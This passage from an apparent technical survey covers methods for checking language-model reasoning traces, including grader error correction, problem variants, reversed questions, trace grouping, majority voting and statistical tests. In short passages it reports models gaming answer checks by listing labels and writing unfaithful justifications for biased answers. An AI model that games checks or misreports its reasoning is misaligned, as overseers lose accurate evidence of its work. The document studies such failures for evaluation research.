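The strict grader in the second row lowers the score but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that have valid traces, as long as it rejects answers from valid and flawed traces equally often. The lenient grader more than doubles the score, and nearly four in five of the answers it accepts have flawed traces. For judging reasoning, leniency is therefore worse than strictness. The wrong references in the last row fail valid traces and reward a common mistake.

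If θ is the true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the measured accuracy is

p = (1 − r)θ + f(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the error rates in the third row to show that the bias can change direction. With r at 10% and f at 30%, the score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above it. A model that is right 18% of the time scores 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the difference shrinks from 72 points to 43.

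Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy, θ = (p − f)/(1 − r − f). Someone has to estimate r and f by grading a sample of responses by hand. The correction works poorly when the grader is bad, because 1 − r − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when the corrected figures can rank two models in the wrong order. The correction can recover the 18%, but it can't identify which of the 408 accepted answers are wrong.

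Wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. Human experts supplied the 16 defective answers among Yeadon and colleagues' 99 physics questions, but programs can also produce wrong answers. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), the program that computed the answers to one set of tax problems failed to apply a rule that an amount could not fall below zero. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

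Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 308 apparent model errors across six physics benchmarks. The physicists blamed the question or the reference in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. Those proportions don't describe all errors on these benchmarks, because on four of the six, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and such questions are more likely to be defective. The review raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained.

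Reviewing every question takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones are likely to have bad reference answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flagged questions using a statistical model of how test-takers' ability relates to the questions they get right. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong or subjective reference answers, compared with 3% of the others.

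### Leaving less room for luck

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade but easy to guess, and the options give away information. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when given the options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends hiding the options, letting the model answer freely and having a second model compare the answer with the reference. The second model's grades agreed with human graders' about as well as the human graders agreed with each other, and the method changed the ranking of several models.

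A whole number from a wide range is nearly as easy to grade and much harder to guess. Benchmark makers sometimes rewrite problems so that the answer takes this form. In an example from *SBSC* (2025), the original answer is a probability of 1/5. In the rewritten problem, the probability is m/n in lowest terms and the answer is m + n, which is 6. But rewriting can lose information. If the correct sum had been 7, a model would have been marked correct whether it found 1/6, 2/5 or 3/4.

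A model is very unlikely to blindly guess a long exact answer, such as a formula or a number to several decimal places. But rule-based graders make more mistakes on such answers, and the question has to specify every detail that affects the answer. Ansari and colleagues describe a question from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, that asks for two counts of quantum states and an energy to three decimal places. The question did not say which of two standard conventions to use, and the energies under them differ by a factor of four, so a model could reason validly and still fail because it chose a different convention from the reference answer.

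Even so, a low chance of guessing does not guarantee a low g, as the iGSM experiments showed.

### Asking several questions that one method should answer

In the rolls problem, response B reached 15 by adding 6 and 9. If the baker fills 5 trays instead of 4, the correct answer becomes 21, but B's method still gives 15. Changing one number therefore shows that B's original answer was right by coincidence, without anyone having to read the trace.

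Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonAgain*, automated this for two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For each problem, GPT-4o did the following:

1. It listed the numbers in the problem and gave each one a name.
2. It wrote a Python program that takes those numbers as inputs and returns the answer.
3. It proposed five new sets of numbers.
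4. It rewrote the problem with each set.

The researchers kept a program only if it gave the original reference answer when run on the original numbers. They then ran it on the new numbers to get a reference answer for each variant. They got 1,389 usable programs from 3,000 problems.

When GPT-4o wrote out its working, its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original GSM8K problems to 75.7% on the variants, and from 84.3% to 50.8% on MATH. It solved every variant of a problem in 59% of cases on GSM8K and 34% on MATH.

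Some of this drop has causes other than flawed reasoning. Human experts found errors in 8 of 100 GSM8K cases and 17 of 100 MATH cases, sometimes because a quantity that had to be positive had become negative. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a model with a sound method may miscalculate. Still, errors in 17% of cases cannot explain a failure to solve all the variants in 66%. The models date from 2024, so the figures show what the method can detect but are weak evidence about current models.

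The gain from variants can be large. Suppose that, for each problem, a model has either a valid method or a flawed one and uses it on every variant. If the variants pass or fail independently, requiring k correct answers changes the formula to

P(valid | all k correct) = saᵏ / (saᵏ + (1 − s)gᵏ).

Suppose the model is asked three variants of each of 1,000 problems from the harder set, where s = 0.1, a = 0.9 and g = 0.1. It has a valid method for 100 problems and gets all three variants right on about 73 of them (100 × 0.9³). It has a flawed method for the other 900 and gets all three right on about 1 (900 × 0.1³). Among the problems that pass, the share with valid reasoning rises from 50% with a single variant to about 99%, but about 27 problems with a valid method fail.

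Independence is a strong assumption, and the *ReasonAgain* results suggest it is false. GPT-4o solved about 80% of the variants of GSM8K problems that it had originally got right. If its failures were independent, it would have solved all five variants for about a third of the problems (0.8⁵ = 0.33), but it did so for 59%. Its failures were concentrated on particular problems, because of its methods, faulty programs or both.

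Correlation is dangerous for judging reasoning when a wrong rule gives correct answers to a whole family of problems. Suppose a problem asks for the largest product of two whole numbers that add up to 10. A model assumes without argument that the answer is always the square of half the sum, and gets 25, which is correct. The rule also works for every other even sum, so only an odd sum can reveal the error. For a sum of 7, the rule gives 12.25, but the largest product is 3 × 4 = 12.

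The next table shows how much a few such rules can weaken the check. In both columns, a flawed method has a 10% chance of being right on a single question. In the right-hand column, half of that chance comes from wrong rules that give the right answer on every variant.

| Variants that must all be right | Share valid if variants are independent | Share valid if 1 in 20 flawed methods works on every variant |
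|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 57% |

With the wrong rules present, a third variant makes the check slightly worse, because 45 flawed methods always pass while valid methods still fail some problems because of occasional slips. More variants of the same kind don't help. Varying the structure is better, for instance by using an odd sum, adding a condition or asking for a different quantity, as Puduppully and colleagues did when they re-asked iGSM problems.

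Models can also pass an answer check without finding the rule a task asks for. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model should find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the grader tests only whether the labels are right. Models trained with RLVR often just listed the labels, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Such a list would be useless on new examples, so testing the answer on examples the model had not seen would catch it.

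Grading errors can be correlated as well. A faulty program gives wrong reference answers for several variants at once, and a model grader may repeat a misjudgement on all of them. Adding graders helps less than one might expect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Asking the question in reverse

Some pairs of questions have answers that constrain each other, so we can spot a contradiction without a reference answer. If a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", at least one answer is wrong.

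In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 such pairs about dates, sizes, places and similar facts. For one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When they swapped the places, it answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

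The researchers sampled ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- its answers to that whole type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points;
- it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

These are the shares of pairs that they flagged:

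| Developer | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%, ChatGPT-4o 0.49%, GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking 0.25% (64,000-token budget) or 0.04% (1,024-token budget) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
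| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B (without instruction training) 3.25%, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 1.23%, DeepSeek R1 0.37% |

The lowest rate partly reflects caution, since a model can't contradict itself when it declines to answer. With the 1,024-token budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget.

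Ambiguous questions are a concern for most of the models with low rates. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of pairs and found about 2% ambiguous, which is more than the share flagged for nine of the sixteen entries in the table. But the pattern also appeared in a separate test that removed one source of ambiguity by comparing the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, and the longitudes of places with nearly the same latitude. The researchers also took 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, and an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

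Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the traces are unfaithful. They argue that the wording of a question biases the model towards yes or no, and that the model then writes an argument for that answer without mentioning the bias. A contradiction alone doesn't establish this, because the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls. That could explain the pairs where the model's only fault was giving different facts in the two traces, which made up 52% of the flagged pairs for the median model. It can't explain the 18% where the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

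Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model with the wrong release date for a film will answer both questions consistently and get both wrong. Like the wrong rule about products, this error affects every version of the question in the same way.

### Putting the answer back into the problem

A reader can also work backward from the answer to test whether it fits the problem. If 15 rolls remain and the baker sold 9, there were 24 at the start, which matches 4 trays of 6. Response C's answer of 14 fails because 14 + 9 is 23, not 24. This check doesn't need a reference answer, so it can catch a wrong one.

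*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the conditions that an answer must meet and then test the answer against them, with software doing the algebra and arithmetic. If the answer fails, the model revises either its solution or the list, since the list may be wrong. If the answer passes, the system checks the solution step by step and accepts it only if it passes this check too. On 170 competition problems, using both checks produced more correct final answers than using either alone.

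The step-by-step check is needed because an answer can fit every condition without answering the whole question. One problem in Guo and colleagues' collection asks for all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². Substituting m = n = 0 gives 0 = 0, which confirms that solution but doesn't show whether there are others. Similarly, 5 × 5 = 25 shows that two numbers adding up to 10 can have a product of 25, but not that 25 is the largest possible product.

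Substitution can sometimes settle whether an answer is correct, as with the six consecutive primes in Ren and colleagues' example. In the baker's problem, too, 15 is the only number of rolls that fits. But response B passes the same test even though its trace is flawed.

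## Deciding when two traces contain the same reasoning

Several traces for the same problem hold more information than a single trace. They may agree on a step, contradict each other or reach the answer by different methods. To use that information, we need a rule for deciding when two traces contain the same reasoning.

We can write the rule as a function f that gives each trace a label. Two traces t and u count as the same if f(t) = f(u). The label could be the whole text, the final answer or something in between. Traces with the same label form groups that never overlap and don't depend on the order in which we look at the traces. Some of the methods below compare traces in pairs instead, which doesn't guarantee either property.

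### Five traces at seven levels

Suppose the baker in the rolls problem still fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, but sells 6 rolls instead of 9. Now 18 remain. A model might write these five traces:

| Trace | Text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24. The baker sells 6, so 24 − 6 = 18 remain. | 18 |
| 2 | With six rolls on each of four trays, there are 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. Once the baker has sold 6, 24 − 6 = 18 are left. | 18 |
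| 3 | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24. A tray holds 6, so 24 − 6 = 18 remain. | 18 |
| 4 | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 26. The baker sells 6, so 26 − 6 = 20 remain. | 20 |
| 5 | The 6 rolls sold would fill one tray, so 4 − 1 = 3 trays' worth remain, which is 3 × 6 = 18. | 18 |

Traces 1, 2 and 5 are valid. Trace 3 is a false positive, because it subtracts the number of rolls on a tray instead of the number sold. It would still give 18 if the baker had sold 9.

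In the next table, a trace's claims are just its equations. The graph also records where each number came from.

| Level | Groups | What the level ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | nothing |
| Paraphrase | 1, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | wording |
| Set of claims | 1, 2, 3 / 4 / 5 | where the numbers in each equation came from |
| Graph with values | 1, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | wording, side remarks and the order of independent steps |
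| Graph without values | 1, 2, 4 / 3 / 5 | also whether the arithmetic is right |
| Plan | 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5 | the details of each step |
| Final answer | 1, 2, 3, 5 / 4 | all of the reasoning |

Traces 1 and 3 contain the same two equations, so a comparison of their claims treats them as the same reasoning. Comparing their graphs separates them again, because the 6 in 24 − 6 is the number sold in trace 1 and the number on a tray in trace 3.

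The right level of comparison depends on the purpose. Someone looking for false positives has to tell trace 3 from trace 1, and comparing claims, plans or final answers discards too much detail for that. Grouping by plan suits someone counting a model's methods, because it puts traces 1 to 4 together and keeps trace 5 separate.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If each entails the other, they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this idea to detect answers that a model had more or less made up:

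1. They sampled ten answers to a question.
2. The first answer started a group.
3. A language model compared each later answer with one member of each existing group and judged, in the context of the question, whether the two entailed each other.
4. If they did, the answer joined that group. If it matched no group, it started a new one.
5. They computed the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c. The simplest estimate of p(c) is the share of answers in the group.

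Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread out across groups. Its value depends on the level of abstraction used to group them. With natural logarithms, the five traces above have an entropy of 1.61 when grouped by exact text, 1.33 by paraphrase and 0.50 by final answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping. But most of those answers were single sentences. Farquhar and colleagues note that longer passages are harder to group because two passages may agree only in part, so the researchers split biographies into separate claims and tested each claim with its own questions.

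Traces are long, and two papers that apply semantic entropy to reasoning avoid comparing whole traces. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) groups traces by their final answers, and *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) compares pairs of steps within a single trace.

Entailment models are also sensitive to differences in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave them 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same meaning. The average similarity was only 0.29. Entailment models could therefore put a trace that spells out every step in a different group from one that makes the same argument briefly.

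Judgements like these need not be transitive, so the groups can depend on the order in which traces are compared. Suppose the model matches a shorter version of a trace with both the full trace and a very terse version, but does not match those two with each other. If the full trace comes first, the shorter one joins it and the terse one starts a new group. If the shorter one comes first, all three end up in one group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that order might matter but reports no noticeable problem in practice. Long traces that partly agree seem more likely to cause problems.

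*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links every matching pair and treats each connected set as a group, so the grouping doesn't depend on order. However, a chain of near matches can put two quite different texts in the same group.

### Embeddings and small changes

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Comparing traces this way is much faster than testing entailment for every pair, but it works badly when a small difference between the texts matters.

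When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the average similarity between the original and changed versions was still 0.91. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that differ by two unimportant words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models did little better than chance on numerical details, averaging 54% on a test where guessing would score 50%.

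A lost "not" or a changed number can make a valid reasoning trace flawed, but may barely change its similarity score. Missing steps may not lower the score much either. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.950 between original traces and versions with the same content in a different order. Summaries that dropped much of the detail still scored 0.889.

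Embeddings also exaggerate differences in wording. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded correct solutions to mathematics problems without changing the approach. Even after light rewording, the embeddings of solutions with the same approach were further apart than those of solutions with different approaches.

Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to fix these problems for short answers. It learned to place correct answers to a question close together and wrong ones further away, and it improved uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 tests. The same training would not suit traces, since it would teach the model that traces 1, 3 and 5 are equivalent just because they all end at 18.

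### Turning a trace into a graph

With a graph, we can compute a label for each trace separately, so the order of comparison no longer matters. For arithmetic, the procedure is:

1. Split the trace into steps.
2. Record the inputs, operation and result of each step.
3. Link each input to the earlier step or the fact in the problem that supplied it.
4. Write out the whole calculation in a standard form, with the inputs to every addition and multiplication in a fixed order.

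The result is a fingerprint, and two traces have the same graph if their fingerprints match. Masking the numbers gives the graph without values.

| Trace | Fingerprint with values | Fingerprint with numbers masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (6 per tray × 4 trays = 24) − 6 sold = 18 | (per tray × trays) − sold |
| 3 | (6 per tray × 4 trays = 24) − 6 per tray = 18 | (per tray × trays) − per tray |
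| 4 | (6 per tray × 4 trays = 26) − 6 sold = 20 | (per tray × trays) − sold |
| 5 | 6 per tray × (4 trays − (6 sold ÷ 6 per tray = 1) = 3) = 18 | per tray × (trays − (sold ÷ per tray)) |

Masking groups trace 4 with traces 1 and 2, since trace 4 uses the same method and only gets the multiplication wrong. Masking also lets us check whether a model uses the same method on variants of a problem with different numbers.

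All of this depends on the third step. A program that links numbers by value alone would treat the 6 rolls sold and the 6 on a tray as the same quantity, so it would miss the error in trace 3.

A language model can do the parsing, but its instructions affect which steps it keeps. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) tells the model to stay close to the trace's own arithmetic and to leave out checks and alternative solutions. These instructions make traces easier to compare, but they would remove the faulty second derivation from the passwords trace that Guo and colleagues counted as flawed. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) merges each unbranched run of steps into a single node, so the result depends less on how finely a trace is split into steps.

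*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes computational graphs as especially natural for arithmetic and for breaking claims into parts. A proof by contradiction or an appeal to symmetry has no obvious standard form. A language model can still link the steps of such an argument, but each node then contains a sentence, and matching sentences has the same problems with entailment and embeddings. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) leaves out the text and keeps only the order of the steps, the links between them and the type of each link, such as inference or repetition. That may be enough to predict the quality of a trace, which is the paper's aim, but traces about unrelated problems can have the same structure.

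### Asking a judge model

It is hard to write a program that recognizes a trace's plan, so researchers often ask a language model to group traces by plan. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to put correct solutions in different groups only if they differed in their mathematical tools, their setup of the problem or their viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of pure geometry. The model first grouped solutions in batches of up to eight. It then grouped one representative from each of those groups, and the other solutions went wherever their representative was placed.

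With simpler prompts, the judge split the solutions too finely, sometimes because of differences in notation or an extra check. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and tells the judge to merge groups when in doubt. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instead separates only completely distinct strategies, while *FlowBalance* (2026) separates solutions that use substantively different mathematical objects or tools. A count of a model's "different methods" therefore depends partly on the judge's prompt.

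People also disagree about whether two solutions follow the same plan. Lee and colleagues had two people label each of 80 pairs of solutions as using the same approach or different ones. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves, and the judge matched the resulting labels on 85% of all pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones.

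In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each grouped the same summaries of solutions. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.72. They might have disagreed more if they had been given the full solutions and had to work out each strategy themselves. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that summarising solutions first makes the grouping more consistent, but a misleading summary will mislead every judge that relies on it.

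A judge becomes less reliable when a model trains against it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that a Qwen judge labeled as different from one another. The number of approaches fell by 18% as measured by the Qwen judge and by 38% as measured by the GPT-5.2 judge, which was not used in training.

### Voting on the final answer

Self-consistency, a common way to use several traces, samples multiple responses and returns the most frequent final answer, so it groups traces by final answer alone. In the rolls example, four of the five traces end in 18, so it returns 18, and the false positive counts as much as a valid trace.

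Voting works well when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over seven values, each value gets 10% of responses, and with enough samples the right answer almost always wins. If 40% of responses give the same wrong answer, that answer wins instead, and more samples make this more certain.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures how often a vote over 64 samples does worse than a single sample. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, this happened on 56.6% of the problems in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for one model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise, because voting can lose only 10 percentage points on a problem the model gets right 10% of the time but can gain 40 on one it gets right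 60% of the time.

Agreement among sampled answers is a more reliable sign of correctness on some problems than on others. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 responses per mathematics problem. Very frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. By contrast, a study cited by Althoubi found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on GPQA-Diamond 48% of the time even when over 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi treats that figure with caution because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

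Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about the models fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it.

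In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this agreement comes from a model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question. In five open-weight models, independent draws based on these tendencies reproduced nearly all of the agreement. This explains why sampling the same model again doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy has the same weakness. Althoubi cites a test in which semantic entropy did worse than chance at detecting errors on questions where all fifteen samples agreed on a wrong answer.

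Using different models helps less than one might hope because they share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Agreement on an answer should be stronger evidence when the traces use different methods, because a mistake in one method may not occur in another. Lee and colleagues found that voting over a fixed number of samples became more accurate as the samples covered more approaches.

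### Looking for consensus among the steps

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, look for agreement on the steps of a trace as well. They assume that correct steps recur across samples and flawed ones usually don't. Their method, CRAFT, builds a new trace from the steps that recur:

1. It samples five traces.
2. It finds terms that are common across the traces and removes steps that contain unusually few of them.
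3. A language model turns each trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical relations as links, and CRAFT combines the graphs.
4. Each link gets a weight based on the model's confidence in it and the overlap in wording between the two steps. CRAFT averages this over all five traces, counting a trace without the link as zero.
5. It deletes links with an average weight below 0.3, along with any steps that have no links left.
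6. It puts the remaining steps in order, and the model writes a new trace from them.

A link that appears in only one trace can average at most 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it. In the five traces about rolls, this rule would probably remove the slip in trace 4, but it would also remove the valid method in trace 5. Trace 3 would add support for 24 − 6 = 18, even though it subtracts the wrong quantity.

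CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons with twelve other methods. On a set of olympiad problems, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 61.6% with an ordinary trace, 63.8% with voting and 73.4% with CRAFT. However, little of that gain seems to come from consensus. In a separate run, CRAFT scored 75.6% with five traces and 73.8% with only one, which had no others to be compared with. Consensus mattered more for GPT-5.4-nano on another set of competition problems, where CRAFT scored 54.9% with five traces and 48.8% with one.

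These scores also don't show the method's mistakes, since it could raise accuracy overall while overturning many correct answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting separately how often a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one and how often it does the reverse.

Ling and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that most steps were correct, because consensus would otherwise have amplified the errors. But that inference judges the steps by the final answers. The new traces also scored higher on automatic measures of fluency and agreement with the problem, but those measures don't show that each step follows from the earlier ones.

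CRAFT's assumption fails when traces share a misconception. In the earlier problem about the largest product of two whole numbers that add up to 7, suppose four traces square half the sum, while the fifth lists the possible pairs and finds the right answer. CRAFT would keep the wrong rule because only that rule recurs. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this risk on hard problems. It is unclear how common shared misconceptions are, because Althoubi and the study of Colombian law measured repeated wrong answers rather than repeated wrong steps, and different errors can lead to the same answer.

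Traces for the same question may contradict each other. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues describe a question about the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. GPT-4 answered "American" four times and "Canadian", the correct answer, once. The majority vote was therefore wrong, but the traces gave conflicting information about the actor. Xu and colleagues used an entailment model to score how far each pair of traces supported or contradicted each other, then combined this with the number of matching answers. Compared with counting answers alone, this raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers, which balances missed errors against false alarms, by an average of 5.1 points. The entailment model would have found no contradiction about the actor if all five traces had made the same mistake.

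## Choosing the level of detail for a statistical test

Once traces have labels, we can test whether a property of the reasoning, such as its plan, its length, or whether it includes a check, predicts a correct answer. Let T be the trace, f(T) its label, and Y the result of the answer check, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The simplest test compares the share of correct answers among traces with different labels and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

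Whether this test can work depends on the level of detail used to group the traces. If we group them by exact text, almost every trace of substantial length is unique, so each group holds only one. If we group them by final answer alone, the groups are large, but all the traces in a group pass or fail together on a single question, so the label predicts correctness perfectly without describing the reasoning.

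### What grouping loses and what it gains

The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is 0 when A and B are unrelated. The data processing inequality states that

I(f(T);Y) ≤ I(T;Y).

A label computed from a trace can't contain more information about the answer's correctness than the trace does. It contains as much only if it keeps everything in the trace that bears on correctness. This assumes that the label depends on the trace alone. A judge who sees the reference answer while grouping traces can add information about correctness that wasn't in the trace.

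Grouping can still make a test more powerful (more likely to detect a real difference). The inequality describes what someone could learn from unlimited data, but a test uses a limited number of traces.

Suppose a model writes 400 traces for one question. Half follow a plan that is right 80% of the time, and half follow one that is right 68% of the time. Each plan comes in ten equally common wordings, which don't affect correctness. If we group the traces by plan, a standard chi-square test at the 5% level detects a difference about 78% of the time. If we group them by plan and wording, we get 20 groups of 20 traces, and the same test detects a difference only about 30% of the time. The finer label contains exactly as much information about correctness, but the test now compares 20 small groups instead of two large ones.

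### Groups that are too coarse

If a group mixes traces that differ in something important, a test can find an effect that isn't there. Suppose plan A is 90% accurate and the model writes it briefly in 90 of 100 samples. Plan B is 50% accurate and the model writes it at length in 90 of 100 samples.

| | Short traces correct | Long traces correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
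| Plan B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Both plans | 86 of 100 (86%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Short traces are 32 percentage points more accurate than long ones when the plans are pooled, but length makes no difference to accuracy within either plan. The plan is a confounder because it affects both length and accuracy. The pooled figures are still useful to someone who must pick a trace without knowing its plan, since a short one is more likely to be right. But making the model write less without changing its plans would not improve its accuracy.

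Real pooled data can't separate these explanations either. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 93.3% for medium-length traces and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. Accuracy was roughly flat for QwQ and Qwen3. Long traces may hurt DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, or it may write them on problems it is already likely to get wrong. Adjusting for one variable can also reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) correlated the difficulty of programming problems with a measure of how direct a model's reasoning was. Correcting for length changed the median correlation for six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41.

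Coarse groups can also hide a real difference. For example, a model might solve 200 variants of the rolls problem, each with different numbers, producing one trace per variant. In 100 traces, it works out how many rolls the baker made and then subtracts. In 50 of these, it subtracts the number sold, which is sound, and gets 45 right. In the other 50, it subtracts the number on one tray and gets only the 5 variants right where the baker happened to sell exactly one trayful. In the remaining 100 traces, the model counts in trays, often makes mistakes with the fractions, and gets 50 right.

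A judge who groups by plan would put the sound and unsound subtractions together. Both plans would then score 50%, so the label would contain no information about correctness. Splitting the first group into its sound and unsound halves would show a difference of 80 percentage points between them. The label would then contain about 0.27 bits of information about correctness, out of the 1 bit needed to determine whether each answer is right.

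### Traces in the wrong group

Even at the right level, a judge will put some traces in the wrong group. Suppose there are two equally large groups with accuracies a and b, and the judge misplaces a share e of each, regardless of whether the answers are right. The observed accuracies are (1 − e)a + eb and ea + (1 − e)b, so the observed difference is

(1 − 2e)(a − b).

The sample size needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that difference. If the difference shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, the test needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples.

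| Share misplaced | Observed difference if the real one is 10 points | Increase in the sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times |

Studies often report the share q of pairs of traces that a judge classifies correctly, rather than the share e of individual traces it misplaces. If the pairs are random and the judge's mistakes are independent, then (1 − 2e)² equals 2q − 1. A judge that classifies 85% of pairs correctly, as GPT-5.2 did when it grouped solutions by approach, would misplace about 8% of traces and raise the sample size needed by a factor of 1.4.

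These errors only weaken a real effect, but errors that depend on whether the answer is correct can create a false one. Suppose both plans are 70% accurate, with 100 traces each, and the judge mislabels 6 of plan A's 30 wrong traces as plan B. Plan A then appears to be 74% accurate and plan B 66%. A judge could easily do this if it can detect wrong answers and tends to assign them to plan B. Researchers therefore have to label a sample by hand and measure the judge's errors separately for right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues, who studied the same kind of correction for graders, show that this sample has to be much larger when the judge's accuracy is close to chance.

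### Comparing long and short traces with the same plan

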